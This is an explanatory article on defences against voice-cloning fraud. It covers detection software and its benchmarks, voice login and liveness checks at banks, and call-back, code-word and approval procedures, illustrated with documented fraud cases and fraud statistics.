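Telling people to listen for a robotic voice is weak protection. At the error rates in Müller and Choong's game, someone who followed that advice would miss about four in ten clones from commercial services and wrongly suspect about a third of real callers.

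### How detection software reaches a verdict

Detection software looks for traces that synthesis leaves in the sound. It doesn't ask the caller to do anything, as some liveness checks do, or look for a watermark that the cloning service added. It usually works in four steps:

1. The software converts the audio into numbers. Older detectors calculate features that engineers chose, such as the energy in each frequency band. Many newer ones use a large neural network that has already learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings.
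2. A classifier, which has learned from examples labelled real or fake, looks for patterns typical of fakes.
3. The classifier gives the clip a score for how likely it is to be synthetic.
4. The software flags the clip if the score is above a threshold.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. Researchers often summarise a detector by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine speech it flags. A detector with an equal error rate of 5% misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine clips at that threshold.

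Researchers find the threshold that gives the equal error rate after the test, when they know which clips are fake, but a bank has to choose its threshold in advance. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026), one detector had an equal error rate of 11.2% on recordings collected online. With the threshold carried over from its original benchmark, it missed about 0.3% of fakes but rejected 78.7% of genuine speech.

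### From benchmarks to recordings in the wild

The best-known benchmarks come from ASVspoof, a series of academic challenges. Leading detectors now have equal error rates below 0.3% on the 2019 edition, whose fakes predate modern cloning tools. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder edition with many more speakers, more varied recording conditions and attacks designed to fool detectors.

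Results on ASVspoof 5 vary widely. A detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an equal error rate of 3.60% overall, but between 0.48% and 7.74% depending on which system made the fakes. Neural Defend, which sells detection software, reports 0.14% for its own ARCAS 290M model.

Detectors have often done much worse outside the benchmark they were built for. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), error rates rose by about 200% to 1,000% when researchers first tested detectors on In-the-Wild, a collection of clips found online. Newer detectors do much better on that collection, and the best model in *DetectZoo* (2026) had an equal error rate of 1.20% on it. But a good score on In-the-Wild may not carry over to other test sets. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) describes a model with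 error rates of 0.03% on In-the-Wild and 31.94% on ADD 2022.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that people had circulated in 2024. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so guessing would score 0.5. Open-source audio detectors had an AUC that was on average 48% lower than on academic data, and no open model for audio, images or video exceeded 0.58. Commercial products did better. The best of eight audio detectors classified 89% of clips correctly, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026).

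The latest results are much better. *Speech DF Arena* (2026) is a leaderboard that combines 14 datasets. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports a pooled equal error rate of 1.45% for its own detector on those datasets, and between 1.6% and 2.3% for the three best public entries, from Modulate, Resemble AI and Hiya.

A second leaderboard, from the company Podonos, tests detectors on 4,524 English clips, half of them made by about 25 current speech generators. It scores each detector at its normal threshold. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the results from 29 October 2026. Two Neural Defend models led with three errors each, and 13 of the 28 systems got at least 95% right. But Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes, Reality Defender flagged as fake 53.7% of the genuine clips it accepted for analysis, and most of the open-source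 detectors did little better than guessing.

### Why detectors fail outside the laboratory

Unfamiliar generators are one of the main causes of detector errors. In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026), four detectors had equal error rates of 37% to 50% on fakes from one source, but 3% to 10% on fakes from two others. A detector's average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will handle the tool a particular criminal uses. Criminals can also switch to a new tool as soon as it comes out, before the detector's developer has collected examples and retrained the detector.

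Compression can remove the traces a detector relies on. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector's equal error rate on real-world recordings rose from 8.28% to 25.13% after heavy compression but barely changed after light compression. Call software also suppresses noise, which alters the speech further. For *RTCFake* (2026), Xue, Yi and colleagues sent speech through Zoom and other platforms to build a dataset of about 600 hours with these distortions.

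Developers can make detection software more accurate by training it on realistic calls. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) added the effects of phone calls and other channels to their training data and reported a 57% improvement in accuracy on a real-world benchmark. They found that realistic data mattered more than a larger model.

Playing a clone through a loudspeaker and recording it again reduces detectors' accuracy even more. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* cites a dataset of such recordings, EchoFake, on which detectors without special training had equal error rates of 38% to 56%. A criminal who holds a phone up to a laptop playing a clone does much the same thing, possibly without meaning to evade detection.

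Distress calls pose further problems because most research uses neutral speech read aloud, and most detectors analyse a complete recording instead of a live stream, as *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out. A caller who sobs for twenty seconds and then hands over to a "lawyer" gives the software little cloned speech to analyse. In the Podonos test, Reality Defender gave no verdict on any clip shorter than 1.5 seconds.

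Language may matter too. In-the-Wild is in English and ADD 2022 is in Mandarin, so the change of language could partly explain the jump from 0.03% to 31.94%, though the recordings also differ in other ways. The Podonos leaderboard doesn't show whether language matters, because all its clips are in English.

### A million calls with 100 clones

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when clones are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million calls to a bank use a clone of a customer's voice, and that a detector makes 5% errors in both directions. It catches 95 of the clones. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900 calls, or 49,995 genuine callers. The share of flagged calls that really are clones is:

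95 ÷ (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2%

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many fakes. About 80% of the clips in the ASVspoof 5 test set are fake, according to *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026). With that mix, nearly 99% of the clips the same detector flagged would be fake.

The bank can improve the result by screening only risky payments. Suppose callers ask to send a large sum to a new account in 2,000 calls, including 60 of the 100 clones, and the bank checks only those calls. The table compares this with checking every call, both for the 5% detector and for one with the error rates of the Podonos leaders (0.1% for genuine clips and 0.0% for fakes).

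| Calls screened | Detector | Clones caught | Genuine callers flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 5% errors | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| All 1,000,000 | Podonos leaders' rates | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 2,000 risky ones | 5% errors | 57 | 97 | 37% |
| 2,000 risky ones | Podonos leaders' rates | 60 | 2 | 97% |

If staff spend $10 checking each flagged call, the 5% detector costs about $5,300 per clone caught when it screens everything and $27 when it screens only risky payments. But the narrower screening leaves 40 clones unchecked. Some of those callers may be changing a phone number or resetting a password to prepare for a later theft, so the bank would want to count such requests as risky too.

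The number of clones in the example is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. If the million calls included 1,000 clones instead of 100, about 2% of the flags from the detector with a 5% error rate would be correct. The low error rates in the table are also optimistic, because they come from clean recordings rather than phone calls.

### Detectors in call centres and on phones

A detector in a bank's call centre can help only if the criminal calls the bank. In a distress call, the criminal uses the cloned voice to deceive a relative, such as a grandmother, and if she then phones her bank to make a transfer, the bank hears her real voice. The detector also misses fake-executive calls, because a real employee makes the payment. To catch these frauds, a detector has to run on the victim's phone, in the phone network or in the firm's meeting software.

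On a personal phone, false alarms are the main problem. A detector that flags 5% of genuine calls would give someone who gets five calls a day about 90 false warnings a year. If one call in 10,000 used a cloned voice, as in the bank example, that person would get a cloned-voice call about every five and a half years. By then, most people would be ignoring the warnings or would have turned them off. Screening only unknown numbers would reduce false alarms, but it would miss criminals who fake a relative's number.

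At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, false warnings would fall to about two a year, which most people could tolerate. Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle either, since several vendors on the Podonos leaderboard report processing a clip in under a tenth of a second. But they measured this on their own hardware, which may be much more powerful than a phone.

A phone that shows no warning could also give false reassurance. A perfect detector of synthetic speech would have given no warning during the Dominican ring's calls, because the openers were people. It would also flag some harmless calls, such as those from people who can no longer speak and use a synthetic version of their own voice.

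### Vendors' figures and independent tests

Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* reports that detection companies all publish accuracy figures of around 99%, each from a test set and threshold the company controls. The Podonos leaderboard is a better guide because Podonos keeps the correct answers private. It is only partly independent, since most vendors run their own detectors and submit the results. Under rules from October 2026, a vendor also sees its score before deciding whether to publish it, so bad results may never appear.

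Podonos ran three of the commercial systems itself, and they scored 98.1%, 83.5% and 71.3%. The other 15 commercial entries all scored at least 87.8%. This is the pattern one would expect if vendors were hiding poor results, but three systems are too few to prove that they are.

Another weakness is that the genuine clips come from three public collections, mostly of people reading aloud, so a detector may have been trained on the same speakers. Podonos has made versions of the test that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls, but Selvarajan and colleagues note that it hasn't published results for them. A bank would learn much more from those results than from the difference between 99.5% and 99.9% on clean audio.

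All of these tests count correctly labelled recordings, and none measures money saved. A field trial could measure savings by screening a random half of calls and comparing fraud losses between the two halves. It would have to include a very large number of calls. If 100 in a million calls used a clone and 1% of those succeeded, a million unscreened calls would contain about one successful fraud.

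The trial would also have to count losses to human impersonators, because criminals whose clones the detector catches may go back to using their own voices. If they all did, even a perfect detector would prevent only the amount by which cloning had increased losses.

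## Liveness checks and voice login at banks

Besides searching a caller's voice for traces of synthesis, a bank can compare it with a sample the customer recorded earlier, which is how voice login works. It can also run a liveness check, which tests whether a voice or face comes from a live person present at that moment rather than from a recording or a synthetic source.

### How voice login works

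A customer first enrols by recording a sample. The Australian Taxation Office asks callers to say "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, according to ATO's *Voice authentication* page. The Irish bank AIB uses "My Voice is my Password", as AIB's *What is Voice ID?* explains. Software turns the recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers much like the speaker embedding in a cloning system. On later calls it makes a new list from the caller's speech and works out how similar the two are. A common measure is cosine similarity:

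similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here, a is the stored voiceprint and b is the list from the call. The score is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 if they have nothing in common. The caller passes if the score is above a threshold.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose a strict threshold that let in only 0.01% of other speakers, but those speakers weren't imitating anyone. Cloning software tries to reproduce what is distinctive about one person's voice. The similarity score measures the same thing, so a better clone gets a higher score.

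The researchers cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The login software accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones, depending on the system. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. A higher threshold therefore wouldn't solve the problem. At 0.68, the software would still accept roughly half of the best system's clones and would lock out many genuine customers.

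These rates may not apply to a real bank, because Hong and colleagues built the login software from a published design and describe no test over a phone line. Some evidence comes from working systems, but it doesn't include success rates. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites independent audits in which testers got past banks' voice logins with easily available cloning tools. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds account with a clone made from five minutes of his speech, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*.

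*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) found that no clone from an "instant" cloning tool could activate Siri or Bixby, phone assistants that check how their owner says a set phrase. This may be because such systems learn the owner's way of speaking as well as the sound of the voice. But cloning tools have improved since then, and criminals have time to prepare if a bank publishes its set phrase on its website.

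Human experts can make the same mistake as the software. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) describes a case study in which forensic voice examiners found support for the conclusion that synthetic recordings came from the real speaker. They didn't flag the recordings as synthetic even when they explicitly considered that possibility. Comparing voices can show whose voice a recording resembles, but a bank needs a separate check that a person is speaking.

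### Three kinds of liveness check

A criminal can play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into the phone's microphone, which specialists call a presentation attack, or insert it directly into the call's audio stream, which they call an injection attack. Some checks work against only one of these attacks.

Passive checks only analyse the signal, as detection software does. Delgado and colleagues at Microsoft tested this approach for telephone banking by having 80 people act out genuine and fraudulent calls to a call centre. When set to flag 1% of genuine speech, their preferred detector caught 88.2% of injected clones but only 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. Other passive checks look for the distortion that a loudspeaker adds, which an injected clone doesn't have.

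A passive check makes voice login harder to beat because a clone has to pass both the check and the voice match. If the most successful clones in Hong and colleagues' test faced this detector, and the two systems' errors were unrelated, about 10% of injected clones (0.827 × 0.118) and 20% of played ones (0.827 × 0.237) would get through. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different experiments. They could also be too low, because the equal error rate of Hong and colleagues' own detector rose from 0.83% to 24.84% on speech from eight systems that weren't in its training data.

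A challenge requires the caller to do something unpredictable. A random phrase defeats a clip prepared in advance, but a criminal using live voice conversion can read the phrase aloud. Some researchers therefore ask for sounds that cloning software reproduces badly, such as whispering.

Checks on the device and channel don't depend on how the voice sounds. In *CallShield* (2026), the customer's device shares a secret key with the receiving side, which sends a fresh random number during the call. The device hides a cryptographic answer in the audio. Even a perfect voice clone fails without the key, as does an answer recorded from an earlier call. The system carries only 25 bits a second, so the 64-bit random number alone takes about 2.6 seconds to send. It also can't verify who is holding the device.

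| Check | Clone played to the microphone | Clone inserted into the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Search for traces of synthesis | Works, but playback hides some traces | Works better |
| Search for loudspeaker distortion | Works | Doesn't work |
| Random phrase | Stops prepared clips, not live conversion | Stops prepared clips, not live conversion |
| Whispering and similar tasks | Works if the software can't reproduce the sound | Works if the software can't reproduce the sound |
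| Search for a fake microphone or camera in the bank's app | Doesn't work | Works if the app can spot it |
| Secret key on the customer's device | Works unless the criminal has the device or key | Works unless the criminal has the device or key |

### Asking the caller to whisper

*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed asking suspicious callers to do a task that would distort a cloned voice, so that software or the person on the call could notice the distortion. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea in *PITCH* (2024). They recorded 100 people doing 20 tasks, then used voice-conversion software to make 1.6 million fakes in which each participant impersonated the others.

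When speakers performed no task, the scoring method could barely tell fakes from real speech. Its AUC was 56%, and guessing would give 50%. The AUC averaged 88.7% across the ten best tasks. Cupping a hand over the mouth and saying foreign words each reached 97%, and whispering reached 92%. Clapping (51%) and reading slowly (55%) were little better than guessing.

The researchers also asked people to judge a harder set of clips, in which the fakes were high-quality and matched the target's voice. People were right 72.6% of the time on their own and 79.4% when they saw the software's verdict. Letting the software decide whenever a person was unsure raised this to 84.5%. The software alone was right 87.7% of the time, so accuracy was lower with a person in charge. One reason is that when the software was wrong, it led people into a mistake in 29.8% of cases.

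Genuine callers can fail these tasks too. Listeners judged that participants had done the task properly in only 86% of the real recordings they checked, and in 43% of those that required holding the nose. The participants were aged 18 to 65 and had signed up for a study. A bank's telephone customers include older people and people with speech or hearing problems, who might find the tasks harder.

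The tasks may also stop working as cloning improves. Software trained on recordings of whispering, for example, should be better at reproducing it. Mittal and colleagues found that six of the nine tasks in the 2023 proposal no longer worked against the newer software they used. Cloning tools have improved since 2024, so a bank would need to retest Mittal and colleagues' own ten tasks before relying on them.

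### Measuring both kinds of error

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test whether a biometric system can resist fakes. It uses two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects.

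A test of video checks shows why both error rates matter. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), six people took a remote identity check, sometimes as themselves and sometimes behind a live face swap. The system accepted 2 of 72 attacks, an APCER of 2.8%, and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions, a BPCER of 11.1%. Its overall accuracy was 94.4%, but a bank with the same BPCER would turn away more than 1,100 of every 10,000 genuine applicants.

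The rate of accepted attacks is very uncertain. With only 72 attacks, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 10%, and the same six people made all the attacks, which adds to the uncertainty. The researchers also left out sessions that timed out. Counting those as rejections could have raised the BPCER and lowered the APCER.

Firc and colleagues used the error rates from ISO/IEC 30107-3 for fakes fed in through a virtual camera, but they note that the standard doesn't cover injection. A vendor's good result under the standard may therefore be no evidence that its product detects injected fakes. This matters for remote account opening, where BioCatch says criminals already use "selfie injections".

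In the video test, a detector's AUC rose from 0.878 when people sat still to 0.988 when they made a series of random gestures. But covering part of the face made one of the two face-swap tools harder to detect, lowering the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840, possibly because the researchers had set up that tool to handle objects in front of the face. They tested only faces, so a bank that also relies on the applicant's voice would need to test voice separately.

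### What happened to telephone banking fraud

Losses from telephone banking fraud have fallen in Britain, when they should have risen if clones were regularly defeating voice login. UK Finance counts a case as telephone banking fraud when a criminal uses stolen details to get into a customer's account by phone and transfers money out. Internet banking fraud is a useful comparison because it doesn't normally involve a voice check. The averages are losses divided by cases.

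| Year | Telephone loss | Telephone cases | Telephone average | Internet loss | Internet cases | Internet average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £29.6m | 10,495 | £2,800 | £101.8m | 20,088 | £5,100 |
| 2022 | £14.7m | 3,076 | £4,800 | £114.1m | 32,036 | £3,600 |
| 2023 | £17.6m | 3,711 | £4,700 | £88.7m | 13,669 | £6,500 |
| 2024 | £16.7m | 3,733 | £4,500 | £77.8m | 9,176 | £8,500 |
| 2025 | £7.9m | 2,904 | £2,700 | £52.6m | 9,562 | £5,500 |

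Losses from telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025, and both losses and cases were the lowest on record. UK Finance calls voice biometrics "an effective prevention tool" but says the decline also reflects falling use of telephone banking, without saying how much each contributed.

Voice checks seem to explain only part of the fall, since internet banking losses also fell, by 32%, and UK Finance says that people are using internet banking less too. If telephone banking losses had fallen at the same rate, they would have been £11.3 million. The other £3.4 million of the fall might be due to voice checks, but it could also reflect a faster decline in telephone banking or a few large thefts that didn't recur. Banks were using voice login well before 2025, so it can't explain a sudden fall that year unless they improved it or enrolled many more customers.

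The average loss fell by similar proportions, 39% by telephone and 35% online, but the number of cases fell by 22% by telephone and rose by 4% online. If the number of telephone banking calls also fell by 22%, the risk per call didn't change. Data on attempted and successful fraud per 100,000 calls, with and without voice login, would show much more about the effect of voice login.

In 2023, when cheap voice cloning was spreading, telephone cases rose by 21% while internet cases fell by more than half. This part of the record is consistent with an effect from cloning, but telephone losses rose by only £2.9 million, and the figures don't show whether the callers used synthetic voices.

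Even if cloned voices caused all telephone banking fraud in 2025, they would account for 1.1% of Britain's unauthorised losses. Their true share could be higher, because a criminal might use a clone to change a customer's details by phone and then steal the money through the mobile app or a card, and those losses would be recorded in other categories. Card account takeovers, for instance, cost £37.8 million, although that figure fell by 10% too.

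Losses may be low because criminals rarely attack voiceprints, so the low losses don't show that voiceprints can resist clones. A criminal also needs the customer's bank details and a usable recording, and often has to pass other checks. Tricking the customer into paying may be easier.

### Who has kept voice login

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. The laboratory tests support a narrower claim, that a voiceprint alone shouldn't be enough to open an account.

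Several institutions still use voiceprints. The Australian Taxation Office was still enrolling callers when it published its *Privacy notice* in January 2026. It tells taxpayers that a voiceprint is secure and saves them from answering security questions on every call. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, defends its system in KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* by saying that a voiceprint never gives access to an account without another check. Santander plans to combine a spoken phrase with a check on the caller's phone number, according to FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever*. The phone number check adds little protection if the bank relies only on the displayed number, which criminals can fake.

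Bank of Ireland announced in 2024 that it would add voice biometrics as part of a phone and customer-records upgrade costing more than €34 million, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. Amazon, which sold voice login to other companies' call centres, stopped accepting new customers for the service in May 2025 and scheduled its closure for 20 May 2026. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025), the consultant Simon Marchand attributed the closure to Amazon's poor handling of the product, not to cloning. Amazon also directed customers to another supplier, Pindrop, so its exit is weak evidence that the technology is obsolete.

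A bank that drops voice login needs something better to replace it. The US Social Security Administration said in *Correcting the Record about Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) that asking identifying questions by phone was "no longer enough to prevent fraud". Banks that keep voice login don't avoid this weakness, because when the software rejects a genuine customer, they usually fall back on PINs, security questions or an employee's judgement. A criminal who fails the voice check may be offered the same alternatives.

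### When the bank is not the one being deceived

Voice login and liveness checks, like a detector in a bank's call centre, do nothing when a criminal has tricked the real customer into making the payment. In 2025, British losses to authorised payment fraud were 73 times those to telephone banking fraud.

A parent who answers a distress call has no voiceprint on file and no software to score the caller. She could ask the caller to whisper or say a foreign word, but she would have to judge the result by ear while frightened, and a sobbing caller could use distress as an excuse to refuse. The test also wouldn't catch a human impersonator.

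## Confirming the caller by call-back, code word or second approver

A parent who gets a distress call in her daughter's voice can hang up and ring her daughter's own number instead of judging the voice, because even a criminal with a perfect clone can't answer the daughter's phone. Security specialists call this out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. A code word tests whether the caller knows a secret, which cloning software can't extract from a recording that doesn't contain it.

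Better cloning therefore doesn't directly weaken either check, and both also work against human impersonators. But a caller with a good clone can still get around them by convincing the victim so completely that she skips the check, or by getting another relative to reveal the code word.

### The procedure for a firm

For a firm, the dangerous moment is a request to pay a new account or to change a supplier's bank details. A sound procedure has five steps:

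1. The employee who gets the request ends the call, or leaves the email unanswered, and pays nothing yet. The caller then has no chance to argue.
2. She calls the supplier or executive on a number that was on file before the request arrived, never one from the email, invoice or call.
3. She asks that person to state the amount and the account number. If she reads them out and asks for a yes, a busy supplier who is expecting some payment may agree without noticing that the account is wrong.
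4. A second employee, who has not dealt with the requester, checks the record of the call and releases the payment. This also limits what a careless or dishonest colleague can do alone.
5. Everyone follows the same steps when the request seems to come from the chief executive, because criminals pose as executives precisely to discourage questions.

Some firms also agree on a passcode with the other party to a transfer. That saves time when the right person is hard to reach, but both sides have to keep the passcode out of their email.

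### The procedure for a family

Families can confirm a caller less formally. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommends agreeing on a secret word or phrase with relatives. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre advise people to hang up on a suspicious call and verify it through another channel.

| Check | What speaks for it | When it fails |
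|---|---|---|
| Call the relative's usual number | Needs no preparation | The relative doesn't answer, or a criminal controls the number |
| Try another relative or friend | Brings in someone calmer, who can call while the victim is still on the line | Nobody knows where the relative is |
| Ask a personal question | Needs no preparation and can be asked during the call | The answer is online, or a frightened relative gets it wrong |
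| Ask for a fixed code word | Works when the relative calls from a borrowed phone | The family has forgotten the word or given it away |
| Ask for a rotating code | An overheard code soon expires | The relative doesn't have their phone |

Calling the relative is the best first choice because nobody has to remember anything, but a frightened parent may not dare to hang up. *The secret codewords that scammers hate* (Germain, 2026) describes a call in September 2025 to Elizabeth Benz, a mother in Buffalo, New York, who heard what sounded like her 16-year-old son sobbing. A man then threatened to kill the boy unless she brought $7,500 to a Walmart parking lot. The boy's brother reached him just in time, at a football game. A victim who is afraid to end the call can still text a relative or pass a note to someone in the room.

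A code word is most useful when the caller has given an excuse for the unfamiliar number, as Brightwell's caller did. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recommends sharing the word in person, memorising it, and asking for it when a relative calls in alarm, especially about money. The person who receives the call should never say the word first. No one should give it to a relative who rings to say they have forgotten it, because that voice could be cloned too.

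*Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) describes a blogger's alternative for families who worry about forgetting a code word or accidentally revealing it. Every member scans the same QR code into an authenticator app, which normally produces codes for signing in to websites. The QR code contains a secret key, which each phone combines with the current time to calculate the same six digits. The digits change every 30 seconds. On a call, each side reads out half of the digits. A criminal who guesses three digits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

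A relative who has no phone can't read out a rotating code, and distress calls often include a story about a lost or confiscated phone. Every grandparent would also have to install the app. For most families, a fixed code word backed up by a call-back seems better.

### How the checks fail

The simplest mistake is to call a number that the criminal supplied. One firm in a payments fraud survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, or AFP (2026), got emails with new bank details from someone posing as a client. Its staff confirmed the details by calling a number given in the emails. The firm avoided a loss only because its system failed to update the details properly and the criminal's account couldn't accept the wire transfer the firm later sent.

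Individuals also make the mistake of calling a number the impostor gave them. In late 2021, researchers posed as a fictitious US government agency and contacted 644 older adults by post, email and phone. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 16.4% fell for the deception. HealthDay's *Experiment Shows Many Seniors Falling Prey to 'Impostor Scams'* (2023) reports that some participants had called a number the fake agency sent them. They may have thought they were checking that the agency was real.

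The number on the display is no better proof of who is calling. In *Users really do answer telephone scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues describe running ten fake phone scams on 3,000 people at a university without warning them. Faking the caller ID had a significant effect in tricking people into revealing their Social Security numbers.

A criminal can also take over a genuine number, for example by persuading the phone company to move it to his own SIM card. The quality of the clone matters again only in this case, because he can answer the call-back in the expected voice. A code word, or a call to a colleague of the person he is impersonating, would still expose him.

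Email accounts and supplier portals are easier targets. CBS News reports that a fraudster got into the account of a Baltimore city supplier on Workday, a business software platform, and submitted fake voided cheques with requests to change the supplier's bank details. Two employees approved the change. The city sent $803,384 and then $721,237 before the fraudster's bank raised the alarm. City rules didn't require staff to phone suppliers about new contact or bank details. A call would probably have stopped the fraud, since the real supplier knew nothing of the change. Staff would have to take the number from an older record, because a criminal with access to a portal can change the phone number first and the bank account later.

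The Baltimore case also shows that a second approver adds little protection if both people look at the same forged documents. Suppose each approver misses one forged request in five. One request in 25 gets past both if they check independently, but one in five still gets through if the second signs whatever the first has signed. Criminals can also deceive the second approver directly. In Williams's account of the Fideuram case, they sent the head of finance a fake message. A video meeting full of apparent colleagues, as at Arup, gives no independent approval when the criminals chose who attended.

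Sometimes an organization believes it requires a second approver when it doesn't. *Investigation into the Transfer of Funds to a Fraudulent Supplier* (2019), by Ottawa's Office of the Auditor General, reports that the city's treasury staff believed the banking system prevented anyone from both creating and approving a transfer. The auditors asked for a test, which showed that any of five people could send up to $25 million alone.

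In July 2018, Ottawa's City Treasurer received a fraudulent email that appeared to come from the City Manager and asked for US$97,797 to complete an acquisition. She approved the payment the same day without following the usual procedure, because she believed the City Manager could override it in an urgent situation. The auditors who investigated the loss recommended telling all managers that they could not override the procedure. Many firms require a senior manager to approve large payments, but that doesn't help if the employee believes the senior manager is making the request.

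Demands for secrecy can keep victims from checking a caller's story. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call to Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, from a man who said a drug cartel had her daughter. She heard a few panicked sentences in what sounded like her daughter's voice before the caller cut them off. He asked whether anyone was with her and ordered her not to speak. Over five hours, she wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter did not appear at the promised meeting place, Del Mastro called her and learned that she had been at work all day.

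A code word might not have helped Del Mastro, because a supposed kidnapper can refuse to put the victim back on the line. Even in a calmer call, a real grandson who has just crashed his car may forget the code word, so the family should treat a wrong answer as a reason to call back, not as proof of fraud. If the relative doesn't pick up, that doesn't confirm the story either. The next step is to ring someone likely to be with them, or to look up the number of the hospital or police station and call it. If the caller insists that the money can't wait for these checks, that is a further sign of fraud.

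### Evidence that the checks prevent losses

The best-known success was at Ferrari. In July 2024, an executive there got unexpected messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna (Lepido, *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, 2024). The messages came from an unfamiliar number and urged him to sign a non-disclosure agreement at once (MIT Sloan Management Review, *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*). On the phone, the caller said he was using a different number because he had something confidential to discuss (Automotive News Europe, *Ferrari saved from deepfake scam involving CEO by one question*, 2024). The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the call ended abruptly.

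The Ferrari case is weak evidence that asking a caller personal questions works. The executive had already noticed slightly mechanical intonation, according to The Star's *Ferrari narrowly dodges deepfake scam simulating deal-hungry CEO* (2024), so he might have refused to pay anyway. The account comes from unnamed people and Ferrari declined to comment, so the claim that the voice was synthetic would also rate a D on the scale for single cases.

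Foiled attempts are also a selected sample. If ten executives ask such a question and three callers bluff their way past it, the seven successes may be retold as examples of quick thinking, while the three failures look like ordinary fraud losses. From these stories we can tell that a question sometimes exposes a caller, but not how often. The same applies to the New York investment firm that stopped its $2.85 million transfer, though that case is at least part of a criminal investigation.

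Ottawa offers a better comparison, because the same office received three similar requests within a few months. In the spring of 2018, someone posing as the head of the public library emailed the City Treasurer to ask for a transfer. The email lacked bank details, so the city contacted the real library head to get them and learned that she had sent nothing. In July, the city paid a request sent in the City Manager's name without checking with him. Five days later, a second email asked for another US$154,238. The Treasurer discussed this one with the City Manager, and the fraud came to light. Contacting the supposed sender thus stopped two of the three requests. The sample is small, all three requests came by email, and the first check happened by luck. Evidence from email fraud is still relevant here, because a call-back doesn't rely on recognizing the caller's voice.

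Surveys show how widely firms use these controls. AFP surveyed 465 finance professionals, mostly at large organisations, and the ratings below come from those who used each control.

| Control | Organisations using it | Users who call it very effective |
|---|---|---|
| Call an authorised contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Require senior managers to approve payments above a threshold | 94% | 52% |
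| Use a passcode that only the two parties know | 42% | 52% |
| Train staff to spot fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

Call-backs got the highest rating of all eight controls in the survey. But the ratings are opinions, often from people who run the controls themselves, and a firm can't easily know about a fraud that never got started. Comparing losses with and without call-backs would be more useful, but only about 28 of the 465 organisations didn't use them.

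Many organisations lost money despite having a call-back rule. About 353 of the organisations surveyed had experienced actual or attempted fraud, and at least 48% of those, or roughly 170, lost money. Even if all 28 organisations without call-backs were among those 170, about 140 that reported using call-backs still lost money. Much of the loss was probably from cheque fraud, which a call about a transfer wouldn't prevent. The survey also provides little evidence about cloned voices, since only 7% of the organisations that had experienced fraud reported a deepfake attempt.

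Audits give reason to doubt that staff always follow the rules their employers report. In August 2021 the Californian city of Palo Alto formally required staff to confirm new or changed payment instructions verbally. For the City of Palo Alto's *Report on Electronic Payment Process and Controls*, auditors looked at two wire templates and ten randomly selected suppliers. They found no documents showing that anyone had reviewed changes to supplier records, so they couldn't tell whether staff had made the calls. The city also hadn't added the requirement to its written policy.

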